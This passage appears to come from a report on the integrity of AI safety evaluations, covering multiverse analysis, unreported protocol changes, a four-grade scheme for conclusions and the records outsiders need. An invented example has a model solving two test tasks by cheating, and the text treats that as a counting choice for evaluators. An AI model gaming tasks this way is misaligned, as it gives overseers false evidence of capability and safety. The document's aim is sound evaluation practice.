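### Running every reasonable version

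When several analyses are defensible, the evaluator can run them all and publish every result. Statisticians call this a multiverse analysis. The closely related specification curve analysis plots the results in order of size and often tests whether the whole set would be surprising if there were no real effect.

Suppose a model clearly solves 10 of the 100 tasks. It solves another two partially, two by cheating and one with a hint. The evaluator can count or reject each of these three groups, which gives eight versions of the result, with totals from 10 to 15. The model passes if the total is 13 or fewer, so it passes in six of the eight versions.

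This does not mean there is a 75% chance that the model is safe. The versions reuse the same outputs, and whoever chooses the set of versions can change the proportion. If the evaluator decides that cheating never counts as success, four versions remain and the model passes in all of them. If cheating always counts, the model passes in only two of the four remaining versions. Adding a trivial choice, such as how to round a percentage, would double the number of versions without adding information.

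Some versions also measure different things, as METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol did, so averaging them would make little sense. An evaluator should first decide what to measure for the safety claim, then vary only the choices that leave that unchanged.

In *IatroBench*, the five models other than GPT-5.2 left out more for patients than for doctors under every AI scorer that Gringras tried, but the average gap ranged from 0.07 to 0.38 points, and for two of the scorers the uncertainty included zero. The scorers disagreed more about individual models, and which model had the largest gap depended on the scorer. Claude Opus 4.6 had a gap of 0.65 when it scored its own answers but only 0.06 under the independent judge that the doctors had checked, while Llama 4's gap rose from 0.38 to 0.83.

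Registering the set of versions in advance prevents an evaluator from choosing the set to suit the result, provided that the evaluator then reports the results for that set. Gringras and Salahshoor registered a specification curve for *Frontier Lag* but did not report one, although they did vary some assumptions separately. The typical paper's models were 10.45 points behind the best on a capability index under the planned assumption of a 180-day delay for papers that gave no test date. Other assumptions about the delay gave gaps from 3.83 to 14.84 points. All of these figures support the claim that research papers lag behind, but the size of the gap depends on the assumed delay.

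### How often do changes go unreported?

In late 2015, the COMPare project at the University of Oxford checked 67 clinical trials in five leading medical journals against the outcomes the researchers had specified beforehand. On average, the trials correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They also added an average of about five outcomes each without declaring them as new. In 58 of the trials, COMPare found problems that called for a correction letter.

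The journals published 23 of the 58 letters, after a median delay of 99 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. *Annals of Internal Medicine* published letters, but its editors cautioned readers against relying on COMPare's assessments and called for a more accurate and nuanced method. Judging whether an outcome has really changed can take expertise, which is a reason for researchers to explain their changes rather than leave outsiders to reconstruct them.

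Psychology has a similar problem. Willroth and Atherton cite an audit in which Claesen and colleagues checked 27 preregistered studies from the journal *Psychological Science*. They found deviations in 25 of the studies, nine of which did not report any. Researchers whose studies were audited said that reviewers had suggested some changes, that others were honest mistakes such as typing errors, and that some details had seemed too minor to mention.

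Both audits were possible because outsiders could read the original plans. *It's Ariely time* (2024) describes a psychology paper whose abstract called the study preregistered. A plan existed, but the paper's statistical evidence did not come from it, and the paper did not disclose this. Readers discovered the discrepancy by comparing the plan with the paper.

Researchers may hide deviations because they expect a penalty for admitting them. Willroth and Atherton asked 34 editors of psychology journals how a deviation would affect their view of a paper, on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). The average rating was 3.3 if the paper reported the deviation openly and 1.3 if a reviewer discovered it. Only a fifth of the editors invited gave usable answers, and those who did may care more about openness than most. An AI developer also has more to lose from an honest record than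 a psychologist does, if the record delays the developer's release.

### Four grades of conclusion

A reader given a long list of deviations must still work out how much of each claim holds. The four grades below would summarise this. They are this report's own synthesis of the practices above, not an established standard.

| Grade | Criterion | What the evaluator may report |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffected | The original protocol worked, its required checks took place, and it supports the same conclusion. | The conclusion, with a note of the change |
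| Supported only under the new protocol | The original protocol does not support the conclusion, but a valid new one does, and its designers fixed it before they saw any results it affects. | The conclusion and the new version number, beside the old result |
| Exploratory | The conclusion depends on a choice that someone made after seeing relevant results, or on a required check that has yet to happen. | A possibility to test on new data |
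| Void | The measurement failed, or the surviving records cannot reproduce the result. | No conclusion in either direction |

The evaluator should consider "void" first, because two versions of a broken test can agree perfectly. If the measurement worked and the records survive, the evaluator should then check whether the original protocol supports the conclusion. If it does not, the timing of the change determines which of the two middle grades applies. If nobody can establish the timing, the conclusion should count as exploratory.

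In the invented case of the AI judge, the claim that the model passes is exploratory, because the head of testing proposed the new scorer after seeing the human total. The original result, that the model solved 16 tasks and did not pass, still stands.

A report should grade each claim separately, because a protocol change can invalidate one finding and leave another intact. In *IatroBench*, the finding of omission harm in five models holds in all three versions in the earlier table, but it remains exploratory until doctors check the main scorer. The finding for GPT-5.2 needs the same check, and it also depends on how the analysis treats blanks and pilot data.

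Rubin points out that researchers have no agreed formal definition of the line between "confirmatory" and "exploratory" analysis. People will still disagree about borderline cases under this scheme, such as when an evaluator changes a prompt after seeing one striking transcript but no scores. A precise record of who had seen what at least lets readers apply a stricter standard than the evaluator did.

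### What outsiders need to check a grade

An outsider can check a grade only if the evaluator has kept the following:

- **Every dated version of the plan**, to establish what the original protocol required.
- **A list of all runs**, including failed and abandoned ones, to show whether the evaluator selected among them.
- **Raw inputs and outputs**, with the model version, prompts, tools, token limit and the reason each answer ended.
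- **Every score for every answer**, including those from scorers that the evaluator later dropped.
- **The analysis code**, so that the outsider can run both versions.
- **An access log** showing who opened which results and when.

*IatroBench* shows how gaps in these records can make results impossible to check. Gringras did not save the hosting service's stated reason for ending each answer, so nobody can tell whether a content filter or the token limit caused GPT-5.2's blanks. He also lost the detailed records behind the 245 main-run scores. The omission scores survive in a published table, which made the recalculation without pilot data possible, but the scores for actively harmful advice do not survive, so outsiders cannot reproduce the averages that include them. Those averages are void by the criterion above, though they may well be correct.

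A released file can also differ from the one used for the published results. In the *IatroBench* score file, scores for five other answers had replaced GPT-5.2's scores for five blank answers. The replacement scores came from outside the normal scoring process, and someone had edited three of the replacement answers before scoring. Gringras disclosed this and used the original records in his analysis. A hash of the score file, deposited when scoring finished, would let outsiders detect such a substitution for themselves.

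In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined more than 100,000 reported AI evaluation results and found that 96.5% of the distinct combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one detail needed to reproduce them, such as the prompt format or the token limit. Their reporting system would make such gaps easier to see. However, it leaves commitments made before a test and changes made during it to separate records such as preregistrations, so a complete card might still not show that the protocol had changed.

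If the logs contain dangerous answers or secret test questions, evaluators can give them in full to an independent third party, as STREAM recommends, and publish only the deviation record, the scores and the grade. The third party would then rerun both versions of the analysis and state publicly whether it agrees with the grade.
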